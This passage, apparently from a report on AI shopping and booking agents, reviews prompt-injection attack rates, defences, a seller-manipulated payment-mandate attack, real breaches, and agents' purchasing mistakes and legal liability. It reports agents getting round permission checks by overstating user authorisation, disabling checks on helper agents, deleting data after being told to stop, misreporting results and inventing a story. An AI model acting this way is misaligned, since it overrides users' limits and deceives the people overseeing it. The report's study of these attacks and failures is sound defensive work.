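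Dishonest claims would be harder to handle. Some users who regret a purchase will falsely say that their agent misunderstood them. To tell these claims from true ones, a provider would have to keep the user's original request.

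## Do the limits hold when an agent is deceived?

A legal duty can settle who pays after a stranger tricks the holiday agent. Whether the agent should have had the parent's card and mailbox depends on what the stranger could do with them. If software keeps the damage small however the agent is deceived, the parent can sensibly let the agent work alone within limits. Otherwise, she has more reason to approve each step herself, and her bank has more reason to block the agent.

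Researchers have measured how often attackers deceive agents and, less thoroughly, how much a deceived agent can still do.

### How often attackers succeed

In 2025, attackers could get most agents to break their rules fairly quickly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules, for instance by revealing private data. More than 60,000 attempts worked, or about 3 per cent. But attackers can keep trying, and nearly every agent broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

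Attackers who studied a particular defence did better still. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences that used methods such as special instructions, extra training and filters. The designers of most of these defences had reported almost no successful attacks. Attacks that the researchers adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

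Models have improved a great deal since then. AI companies publish some of their test results in system cards, which are reports that accompany a new model. VentureBeat summarised the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and *Prompt Injection Robustness* compares that model with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which came two months later. The table gives the share of prompt injections that succeeded:

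| Setting | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer through its screen, one attempt | 17.8% | 0.43% |
| Browsing the web, no extra safeguards | 80.4% | 0.68% |
| Browsing the web, with extra safeguards | 7.4% | 0% |

The older model's results also show why a single average can mislead. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts. When it operated a computer through the screen, attackers succeeded at least once within 200 attempts in 78.6 per cent of test scenarios, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, the rate would have reached 79 per cent after eight attempts and nearly 100 per cent after 200. Some scenarios must therefore have been much harder to attack than others. A low average could also hide a few tasks on which an attacker nearly always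 succeeds.

Later models resisted most attacks in harder tests. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts at each scenario, succeeded 0.41 per cent of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09 per cent against the older Opus 4.8. No attack on Opus 5 worked in 129 browsing scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. In a broader test by Gray Swan, the security firm that hosted the 2025 competition, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes the model as the company's most robust so far on an external test of this kind.

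*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the model resisted 99.99 per cent of commands typed to it directly by an attacker and 97.13 per cent of commands hidden in material it read. The holiday agent mostly faces hidden commands, and about one in 35 of those succeeded in OpenAI's tests. These results don't show that GPT-6 Sol is weaker than Opus 5, because the two companies used different attacks.

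Zero successful attacks in the 129 browsing scenarios would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 2.3 per cent, if the scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks. They probably weren't, because a test can include only attacks that somebody has thought of.

Anthropic learned in August that deception could get past Claude Code's automatic screening mode. An outside firm it had commissioned to attack the mode had failed in all 720 attempts (72 scenarios, ten attempts each). *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of a small number of attempts. His website put obstacles in the way of an ordinary request to summarise a page. The model's reasonable attempts to get past them led it to run his code, although the website never told it to do anything harmful.

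Training a model to ignore strangers' commands does little to stop an attack that contains no commands. Rehberger's sample was too small to give a reliable success rate, but a criminal needs only one method that usually works, and can use it on every agent of the same type until someone fixes the flaw.

An agent can also bypass protections in other software. Since 1995, web browsers have applied the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data. University of Washington researchers tested seven browsers with built-in agents in early 2026. In four of them, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026), a command hidden on one page could make the agent fetch data from another site. The policy still stopped the sites from reading each other's data directly, but the agent had access to both.

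*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells security, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, just as model developers have an interest in good scores. The benchmark's tasks are long pieces of office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. An agent reads far more material in a task like that than when it summarises one page, so an attacker has more places to hide a command.

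Together, these results suggest that casual attacks on the best models now rarely work, but they don't give a rate that is safe to use for predicting losses from a determined attacker.

### What software outside the model adds

According to Penligent, a security company, OpenAI said in guidance from March 2026 that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that con artists use on people. OpenAI recommended designing systems so that a successful manipulation has little effect. The defences that enforce limits outside the model are meant to do this.

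CaMeL is a defence that plans a task before any model reads untrusted text and then tracks where each piece of data came from, but agents complete fewer tasks with it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and workplace accounts. An undefended agent completed 84 per cent of the tasks and CaMeL completed 77 per cent, a reduction of about one-twelfth.

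In return, CaMeL's main protection doesn't depend on how persuasive an attack is. That is better assurance than a low rate of successful attacks, which may rise when someone writes a cleverer one. But the 77 per cent comes from tasks that researchers wrote in advance. CaMeL would probably fail more often on errands that depend on what an email turns out to contain.

Progent checks each of an agent's tool calls against a list of rules. In results its designers published in 2025, it reduced the rate of successful attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark from 41.2 to 2.2 per cent. The 41.2 per cent was measured with an older model. With a current model, far fewer attacks would reach Progent's rules, so it might appear to achieve much less, but it would still matter in the rare cases where the model failed.

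Success rates also miss the unauthorised effects that remain possible, which Zhou and Zhang think tests should measure. Suppose two agents each resist all 100 test attacks. One can email anybody, while software lets the other email only the grandparents and the parent's employer. The two have the same score, but only the unrestricted agent could send the passport scans to a stranger if a later attack worked. To compare them, a tester would put each agent under an attacker's control and record what it could still do.

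That kind of test would also reveal limits that the agent can get around. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases of the model working around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it launched helper agents with permission checks turned off. These events made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, and the model was trying to finish its user's task. But an agent that can turn off a check to finish a task could also do so when deceived. The program that enforces a limit therefore has to run where the agent can't change the program's settings or start another agent that bypasses it.

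### Attacks on signed payments

Enforced limits should hold relatively well in AP2, Google's protocol for agents' payments, because ordinary code does the checking. In August 2026 Aviv and colleagues published an analysis of version 0.2 that lists 48 threats. They considered five ways a company might deploy the protocol, from one shopping agent dealing with one seller's agent to a marketplace that hides many sellers behind one identity.

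To rate each threat, they averaged a standard severity score with a score for how much the agents' autonomy, memory and other features make the attack worse. They then multiplied the result by 0.97, because nobody had yet seen the attacks outside a test. A threat in which an attacker plants misleading material before the agent drafts a mandate, for example, scored

(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.2,

which is just inside the "high" band that starts at 7.0. Eight threats reached that band in at least one deployment design. Eight outside experts rated a sample of the threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell into the same bands as the original scores. The scores assume that a company has no defences beyond those the protocol requires, and they measure severity more than the chance that anyone will attack.

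In one demonstration, a user asks an agent to buy a camera for at most $50 while she is away. A helper agent is supposed to warn her if a proposed mandate goes beyond her request, but a software update has changed its instructions so that it accepts exceptions that seem justified. The seller claims in its terms that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80. Its price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and doesn't name a payee. The shopping agent uses this to draft a mandate with an $80 ceiling and no restriction on who gets the money. The approval screen presents both as normal headroom, and the user approves the mandate. The seller then charges her $80.

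Every signature in this purchase is valid, and the payment is within the signed ceiling. AP2 prevents anyone from altering a mandate once it is signed, but the seller influenced its contents before then. AP2 does not sign the search results, product descriptions, price quotes and messages from other agents that shape a mandate. Aviv and colleagues cite earlier work on a shopping agent built on the first version of AP2, in which malicious product text changed how the agent ranked products and made it leak the user's data, even though the mandates were also signed.

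Their remedy is to treat the seller's text only as data, which could supply a price but never justify a higher ceiling. The approval screen would show the exact maximum, state that the mandate names no payee, and reject any ceiling above the user's own limit. That would stop this attack, provided the screen's software got the original $50 figure from a source the seller couldn't alter.

The other four demonstrations rely mostly on ordinary software mistakes:

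| What the attacker controls | What the attacker gains | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| A tool on a server that several companies share | Details of live purchases, and wallet functions reserved for others | Check which server answers and what role the caller has |
| A small shop on a shared payment platform | Payment tokens of another shop's customers | Record which shop each token belongs to |
| A false entry that the agent finds when looking for a seller | A purchase under the older version of AP2, with weaker protections | Refuse any seller whose protocol details don't match exactly |
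| The shopping agent itself, along with a stolen card | No extra identity check, because the agent reports a low fraud risk | Accept only signed risk information from an approved source |

Banks and shops have dealt with similar mistakes for decades, and better language models wouldn't prevent most of them. A signature on the risk information would be enough to stop the stolen-card attack, even if the shopping agent were entirely dishonest.

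Aviv and colleagues ran all five demonstrations on their own testbed because there was no public AP2 deployment. The results show that the attacks work if a company makes certain mistakes, but not how many companies will make them or whether a card network's fraud checks would catch the payments. The researchers also built a scanner to help companies find these weaknesses. It found all six in one test deployment, but only three of five in another that used several cooperating agents. One of the two it missed was the weakness behind the camera purchase, which lets misleading material reach an agent before signing.

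### Attacks that have happened

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). One of Binance's own AI tools helped the attackers, so people have cited the theft as a warning about agents. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, gives the sequence from Binance's report:

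| Date | What the attackers did | Known role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| June | Got an engineer to download a tampered programming tool, which exposed who worked on the company's crypto wallets | None |
| September | Used a fake job interview to get malware onto a second engineer's work computer | None |
| 20 October | Took over the computers of two engineers who worked on the wallets | They used an internal AI tool from the infected computer |
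| 29 October | Used one of those engineers' stolen credentials to deploy software that emptied the wallets | None |

The AI tool therefore helped the attackers spread from one employee's computer to two others. It isn't clear from Binance's account whether the attackers deceived the tool with a hidden command or used the access the infected computer already had. If they only used existing access, the theft isn't evidence of how well models resist prompt injection, though it shows the danger of an AI tool that connects many employees' computers.

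Ori Segal, who runs a security company called Cybore, attributes the rest of the attack to familiar failures, including reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. "None of it required a model," he told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026) reports that the analytics firm Elliptic traced the stolen money through 12,000 wallets and found no evidence that AI agents had made the decisions about moving it.

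Binance was also slow to withdraw the attackers' access. The first large transfers took four minutes, but the last came almost four hours after the attack began. AsiaOne reports that suspending withdrawals didn't stop every transfer and Binance had to create new procedures for revoking authorisations during the theft. The company and others froze about $2.85 billion, or 45 per cent of the total. Binance has since rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls, and says it is repaying customers.

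Segal calls this the first large incident on public record to raise the question of what attackers can do with a company's own AI tools. A smaller attack had raised the same question in August 2025. Attackers put malware into Nx, a popular set of programming tools, that prompted AI agents already installed on victims' computers to search for passwords and keys. The security company Wiz found that this worked in hundreds of cases, although the models sometimes refused. The agents made the search easier, but the malware could also collect some secrets without them.

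In another attack that month, thieves stole OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chatbot that companies use to talk to potential customers. The tokens gave the thieves the chatbot's access to sales databases, so they could copy records without having to influence a model. Google's security researchers estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations. Tokens with narrower permissions would have exposed fewer records, and tokens that expired sooner would have given the thieves less time.

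Researchers have also found serious flaws before criminals were known to use them. Cross describes EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let an attacker extract data through a prompt injection without the user clicking anything.

None of these cases involves a consumer's agent losing its user's money to a prompt injection. This is weak evidence that such agents are safe, because they have had access to payments for only a few months and a user may never discover that a hidden command caused a strange purchase. The incidents do suggest that companies should expect attackers to target the credentials connected to an agent as well as its model.

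### What a limit contains

Suppose that 100,000 AI agents booking holidays read the same malicious cottage listing. Without a spending limit, each agent that is deceived could send the attacker $20,000 from its user's account. A limit could cap that loss at the $2,300 the user had set aside for the cottage.

| Share of agents deceived | Total loss with no limit | Total loss with a $2,300 limit |
|---|---|---|
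| 1 in 2,000 | $1 million | $115,000 |
| 1 in 200 | $10 million | $1.15 million |
| 7 in 10 | $1.4 billion | $161 million |

In the bottom row, an attacker has found a method that works about as often as Rehberger's. The parent still can't lose more than $2,300, even though every earlier estimate of the risk was wrong. The main advantage of an enforced limit over a model that usually resists attacks is that the maximum loss for one user doesn't depend on predicting what attackers will invent. The limit doesn't stop 70,000 users from losing money in the same week, so a provider that had promised to reimburse them would also want a way to halt payments across all its agents.

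The limit has to be outside the attackers' reach. In *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, Constantin (2026) explains that the attackers ran their software against the service that signs Binance's transfers. A spending cap inside that service might not have held, but one enforced by a separate system could have.

Even when a limit holds, an attacker can still misuse whatever it permits. The camera seller took an extra $30 within an $80 ceiling, and the thieves who stole Drift's tokens read records that the tokens gave them access to. A deceived holiday agent could likewise book the swindler's cottage or give the grandparents the wrong dates.

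Delegation within limits is therefore easiest to defend when the user could afford to lose everything the limit allows. The parent might accept that risk for a $40 grocery order, and perhaps for the cottage if her card company would refund a fraud. She would have less reason to accept it for her savings, so a bank's refusal to let agents in looks more sensible there. Asking for her approval helps if the screen shows what the attacker has changed, such as an unfamiliar payee, but a fake cottage at a reasonable price may look fine to her too. A spending limit can't protect the passport scans, so the parent should confirm the owner's address through a source other than the listing before the agent sends them.

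## Can a permission express what the user meant?

An agent can book the wrong holiday even if nobody deceives it. In Wagman's example, the wrong weekend, the distant hotel and the missing bags all fit the $5,000 budget, and every company delivers what the agent ordered. Each is an authorised mistake, meaning an action within the agent's authority that is not what the user wanted.

A spending limit tests only whether the total exceeds $5,000. These mistakes don't raise the total and may well lower it, because hotels usually cost less inland, flights cost less when schools are open, and fares cost less without bags. An agent that tries hard to save money is therefore more likely to make them.

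Signed mandates also don't show that the order matched the person's request, as *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out. In *RAILS*, de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026) distinguish whether the agent was allowed to act from whether its action fulfilled the task. They argue that no payment system determines the second. Their company is developing a payment system that would.

### Why the instruction is never complete

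Authorised mistakes are actions that a permission allows but the user wouldn't want. A narrower permission prevents some of them, but it also blocks some actions the user would want, such as booking a lovely cottage just outside the area they named. To avoid both errors, somebody would have to specify exactly which actions the user would want.

Writing out every condition would take more time than it is worth. If each condition takes the parent 30 seconds to write, that time is worth 25 cents. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the agent books a cottage beside a noisy road, and she would pay $200 to avoid that. A condition ruling out noisy roads would save her 20 cents on average, so she sensibly leaves it out. But if there are 300 problems this unlikely, the chance that at least one occurs is about 26 per cent.

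A parent also can't write conditions for situations she doesn't foresee. If she doesn't know that airlines' agents make counteroffers, she won't forbid her own agent to trade away the bags. Zhou and Zhang compare this to a known problem in software engineering, where people struggle to describe what a system should do before it runs in its real environment.

*Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that people form some of their preferences as they see examples and learn what the options are. Some of her preferences may therefore not exist yet, so W can change during the search.

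People also disagree about how much to leave to an agent. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, had 15 people play shoppers who had delegated purchases of clothes and hotel rooms. In the most favourable case, the item suited the shopper, the price was normal, the purchase was reversible and the product information settled the shopper's main concern. Participants let the agent buy without asking in only 26 of 63 answers to this case. They required confirmation in 33 and ruled out the purchase in four.

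### How agents choose when the user hasn't

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. They asked three AI models to pick a good product for a shopper who had stated no requirements. Because they shuffled the positions and randomly changed prices, ratings and labels, they could measure how much each one affected the choice. The table shows what happens to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10 per cent of the time:

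| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Average rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

Position also affected which products the agents chose. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double the price without losing sales. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top, so what a user had learned about an agent's choices could stop being true after an update.

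No permission check would flag any of this, because a user who asks for a good office lamp has authorised all eight lamps. The newer models followed explicit instructions about budget, colour or brand almost perfectly, but they were less reliable when they had to notice an advantage themselves. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the slightly cheaper of otherwise identical items about 9 per cent of the time.

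*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found similar habits in a larger test of 17 models with over 80,000 trials. In 14 of the models, a higher rating made a product 30 to 80 percentage points more likely to be chosen, a much larger effect than comparable studies find in people.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed agents two matched products, added one sentence to the description of one, and raised its price until the agents chose it only half the time. At equal prices, agents chose the product with the added sentence at least 95 per cent of the time for each of six kinds of wording, but the price increase needed to cancel that preference ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent. On $100 headphones, the strongest wording offset a price increase of about $21. The extra spending is not all waste, since a claim that thousands of people bought a product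 may be useful information if it is true. The study mostly used older models such as GPT-4o.

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace tests whole transactions in a simulated market. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, gave up to 100 customers their own agents, which searched among 300 businesses, questioned the businesses' agents and placed orders. They scored each purchase as

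U = V × F − P,

where V is what the right order is worth to the customer, P is the price, and F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If V is $40 and P is $20, the right order leaves the customer $20 better off, and an order with one item missing leaves her $20 worse off.

When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit for customers. Customers benefited less when the agents had to search for themselves, and less still when the lists of results were longer. Going from three results to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Agents also accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market, so a cottage owner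 gains more by replying instantly than by having a better cottage.

### Whether newer models choose better

Shimizu and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by changing one fact about a purchase at a time. The agents almost always respected the user's price limit. They bought items priced 20 per cent above the limit 0.4 per cent of the time. Under the more permissive instructions, they bought items below the limit at least 91 per cent of the time, whether the price was 12 per cent of the limit or 90 per cent.

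The agents' caution about nonrefundable hotels depended on the user's wording. They held back in 81 per cent of cases when told to buy only if certain and otherwise ask, but in 10 per cent when told to "just buy the best match". A parent who says something similar because she is in a hurry probably doesn't mean to give up her right to a refund. The agents also bought 89 per cent of the items they had been told were a poor match for the shopper's taste. The stronger models handled missing information better, and GPT-5.5 and the Gemini models rarely bought when the product description didn't address the shopper's main concern.

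*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 web tasks. Another model rewrote each task as users of different ages, incomes and levels of expertise might phrase it. On the rewritten tasks, average completion fell from 69 to 44 per cent, and every model lost between 28 and 45 per cent of its original score.

Part of that fall is an artefact of the scoring, which counted it as a failure when the agent stopped at the user's request, for example to review a draft. This happened in 11.2 per cent of the cases that lost points. But in 59.9 per cent, the agent acted on what the user had said and still got something wrong. Only 17.1 per cent lost points solely because the user never mentioned a requirement. These figures suggest that agents often misunderstand users even when the request is clear. They don't cover wishes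 that users haven't formed yet, because every task started from a finished list of requirements. The simulated users may also phrase things differently from real people.

### Bargaining for someone else

A spending limit can make an agent a worse bargainer. In simulated negotiations between buyers' and sellers' agents, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that buyers' agents with large budgets tended to accept a price as soon as it fell within the budget. Agents with small budgets won larger discounts, with a gap of nearly 9 per cent between the largest and smallest budgets. A similar gap on a $2,300 cottage would cost the parent about $200. She might do better to set her real limit in the payment software and give the agent a lower target.

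*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that agents negotiating simulated supply contracts closed over 98 per cent of deals but took about three rounds, where perfectly rational negotiators would have needed one or two. The deals captured about two-thirds of the possible value once the cost of delay was included.

In December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a $100 budget. Their agents then traded real belongings without consulting them again, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel simulated runs, the company secretly gave some people its smallest model, Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus 4.5.

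Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. On average, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median item cost $12. Telling an agent to haggle hard had no statistically significant effect on prices. People who had the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. A user could therefore lose money through poor bargaining for years without complaining.

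### Incidents without an attacker

One agent in Project Deal bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had a budget and a brief description of his tastes. It judged his taste correctly, but it didn't know he had that snowboard and wasn't required to ask him. Another agent, while arranging an outing with a colleague's dog, invented a story about having just moved into a new home. Its permission to send messages didn't cover whether they were true.

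In other cases, the user's instruction was clear, but the agent's access allowed more than the instruction did. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs. The agent had access to his grocery account, where his card was saved, and it ordered a dozen for about $31 in total. That July the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent, which had write access to a live database, had deleted it after he told the agent to make no more changes. The agent told him the data couldn't be restored, but he restored it.

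*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes a similar case, in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox and kept going after she told it to stop. It evidently had permission to delete mail, and nothing outside the model enforced her instruction.

Ordinary software limits could have prevented the egg order and both deletions. The agent looking for eggs didn't need the power to buy them, and the other two could have worked without permission to delete. But no such limit would have stopped the snowboard purchase, because buying a snowboard was a sensible use of the agent's authority. These are individual reports, so they don't show how often agents make either kind of mistake.

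### Instructions that carry more of the meaning

Wagman wants mandates to state the user's priorities, the trade-offs the user accepts or rejects, and the conditions for asking the user. Greenwood has drafted a similar authorisation file, with spending limits, approved sellers, exclusions, preferences and settings for how independently the agent may act.

Shimizu and colleagues tested a simple version, a short card of rules drawn from each person's earlier answers, such as confirming first if the item isn't returnable. Without the card, the 16 models bought in 39 to 87 per cent of the cases where that person had not allowed an automatic purchase. With it, the range fell to 11 to 48 per cent. But the agents also missed 36 per cent of the purchases the person would have allowed, up from 15 per cent without the card. This was a favourable test, because the researchers derived the cards from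 the same cases they used to test the agents.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports an experiment in which 113 participants supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its task. Participants who wrote their own rules blocked 20 percentage points less of this overreach than those who were asked about every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when asked, so a rule that requires asking the user prevents overreach only if she then refuses it.

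An agent could instead learn from the user's decisions. Shimizu and colleagues' software typically predicted about 79 per cent of a person's answers on whether an agent could buy automatically, after seeing 30 to 40 of that person's other answers. But its accuracy didn't carry over between kinds of purchase. For the one person who had judged every case, a model trained on either clothes or hotels was right 83 to 91 per cent of the time in that category but only about 31 per cent of the time in the other. An agent that has learned from a family's grocery orders may therefore know little about how they want to book holidays.

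### Restating the task and asking questions

Before it starts, the agent could send the parent a list of what it has understood: four seats out on Saturday 31 July and back on 7 August, two checked bags, a cottage within ten minutes' walk of the beach, nothing nonrefundable. The parent would probably spot a wrong weekend. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan propose turning such a list into a signed record of required actions, prohibited actions and tests for success, which software could compare with the result. That comparison matters because many of the failures Li and colleagues recorded came after the agent had acted on the user's requirement. The list still can't include a condition that neither the parent nor the agent has thought of.

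Clarifying questions could bring out some of those missing conditions. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to ask them, and it asked them for 85.6 per cent of vague instructions. Choosing a useful question is harder. Only 24 per cent of the 609 questions in Li and colleagues' main experiment were about something the user had left out. When GPT-6 Astra had to ask at least one question before acting, its completion rate on the users' own requests fell from 43.4 to 42.1 per cent. Showing it the user's profile didn't restore the original rate.

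*Beyond expert users* suggests that agents should also offer examples and explanations. The agent could show the parent a cottage on the beach beside a main road and a quieter one 15 minutes away, instead of asking whether she has any preferences about location. Her choice would reveal a preference she might never have put into words.

Another model can also check whether the agent knows enough to buy. Shimizu and colleagues had a cheaper model decide whether the product information settled the shopper's concern. This stopped every purchase in which that information was missing or contradictory. Under the most permissive instruction, it needed about a quarter as many confirmations as asking every time. However, the researchers had created the gaps and contradictions themselves, and those on real product pages may be harder to detect.

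### Time to undo a purchase

An undo period helps with conditions that nobody wrote down, because the parent only has to recognise a mistake. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan propose that payments stay provisional until the checks are complete and an appeal period has ended. So far their proposal is a specification, with no evidence from real purchases.

Air travel already has something similar. US rules have long required airlines to hold a fare for 24 hours or allow free cancellation within 24 hours, if the customer books at least a week before departure. If the agent books the wrong weekend at three in the morning and the airline offers free cancellation, the parent has until three the next morning to cancel and get her money back.

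Someone has to pay for the buyer's freedom to undo a purchase. If a cottage owner expects a one-day undo period to lose her a $2,300 booking 2 per cent of the time, she needs to charge another $46 per booking to make up for it. Buyers might accept an extra $46 on a cottage, but not on a $40 grocery order.

The parent also has to notice the mistake before the period ends. When agents failed at tasks such as sending an email or booking a stay, Li and colleagues' simulated users thought the task was done 56 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of the time after they saw what had changed on the website. Agents sometimes misreported what they had done, so the parent's receipt should use the airline's and the cottage owner's records to show the dates, bags, distance to the beach and cancellation deadline.

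### Whether better agents close the gap

More capable agents should make fewer mistakes on any given task, but people will also give them larger tasks, which involve more choices that the user didn't specify.

Suppose an agent has to make 30 such choices to book a holiday and gets each one right 98 per cent of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that it gets everything right is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 per cent. A later model makes a quarter as many mistakes per choice, so the parent lets it plan the whole summer, which involves 150 choices. The chance of getting everything right falls to 0.995¹⁵⁰, or about 47 per cent, and each mistake may have worse consequences.

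Li and colleagues' results give some support to this concern. When users phrased the requests themselves, models that had done better on the original tasks lost about as large a share of their score as weaker models did (correlation −0.14). But the study tested only nine models, too few to settle the matter, and it didn't give more capable models more demanding tasks. An agent that had planned several holidays for the same family might also need to guess less.

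As agents become more capable, the gap between what users permit and what they mean will probably narrow for tasks people already delegate and appear in larger decisions instead. An agent that once booked a cottage too far from the beach may later find one the family loves, then commit them to renting it every summer for five years because they said they wanted to come back.

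## Who bears the loss from an authorised mistake?

Suppose the holiday agent buys a $600 nonrefundable ticket for Saturday 24 July, a week before the family can travel, and the parent notices the mistake only after the free cancellation period has ended. The airline can normally keep the fare, because it supplied what the agent ordered. Most US states have adopted a law under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The parent therefore has to recover the $600 from her bank, her card company or the agent's provider, or bear the loss herself.

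Who bears the loss depends on how the agent paid and what went wrong. The model may have misunderstood "the last weekend in July", choosing the last weekend that falls entirely in July when the user meant Saturday 31 July and Sunday 1 August. The agent may have ignored an instruction to ask before buying anything nonrefundable. Or a malicious web page may have hijacked the agent and made it buy a ticket for a stranger.

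### US debit cards and bank transfers

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits what American consumers lose when someone takes money from their accounts without authority. Regulation E, which contains the detailed rules, covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from consumer accounts, but not wire transfers.

Bankers Compliance's *Electronic Fund Transfers* reproduces the regulation's definition of an unauthorised transfer as one "initiated by a person other than the consumer without actual authority" and "from which the consumer receives no benefit". The definition excludes a transfer "by a person who was furnished the access device" by the consumer, "unless the consumer has notified the financial institution" that she no longer authorises that person's transfers.

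The text published by the CFPB, the federal consumer finance agency, defines an access device as "a card, code, or other means of access to a consumer's account". The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* gives PINs and telephone transfer codes as examples, so an online banking password seems to qualify.

The exclusion applies even if the person goes beyond what the consumer allowed. If the parent lends her nephew her debit card for $40 of groceries and he buys a $600 television, she bears the whole cost unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting his transactions. She would have to seek repayment from him.

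If the same rule applies to her agent, she loses the $600 when it ignores her instruction about nonrefundable fares. She probably also loses it when the model misreads her request, because she did authorise the agent to buy a ticket. Although the ticket is useless to her, the bank could add that she received a benefit because it is valid.

Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an analysis by a law firm, calls this part of the law largely settled, whether the customer gave her credentials to a person or an AI. But the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from a trade group for retail banks, treats it as an open question whether authorising an agent triggers the exclusion. The Korean journalist 송 reports in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (2026) that the official commentary gives family members and co-workers as examples and doesn't mention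 AI. No court or regulator appears to have tested how the exclusion applies to an agent.

### Whether software counts as a "person"

Regulation E defines a person as a natural person or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. The parent could therefore argue that she never gave the access device to a "person", so the exclusion doesn't apply.

However, the main definition also uses the word "person". A transfer is unauthorised only if "a person other than the consumer" initiated it. If the agent isn't a person, the bank can reply that the parent made the transfer herself using software, as she would with a web browser. The appeal court in Amazon's case against Perplexity reasoned similarly when it called the shopping assistant a tool and treated the user as the one accessing Amazon. That case concerned a different law, but the reasoning that helped users shop through agents could also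 make it harder for them to get their money back.

The bank could also argue that the relevant person is the provider. The provider is an organisation, and a user who stores her bank password with it has arguably given it the access device. This argument is weaker if the agent runs on her own computer and never sends the password to the provider, but the bank could still say that she used a tool.

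Her best reply is that the purpose of the exclusion fits a nephew, whom she knows and can ask for the money, better than it fits an AI agent. She can't judge an agent's reliability in the same way, and its provider may have capped what it will pay her. That is a good argument for changing the rule, but a court would start from the wording, which seems to favour the bank on either reading.

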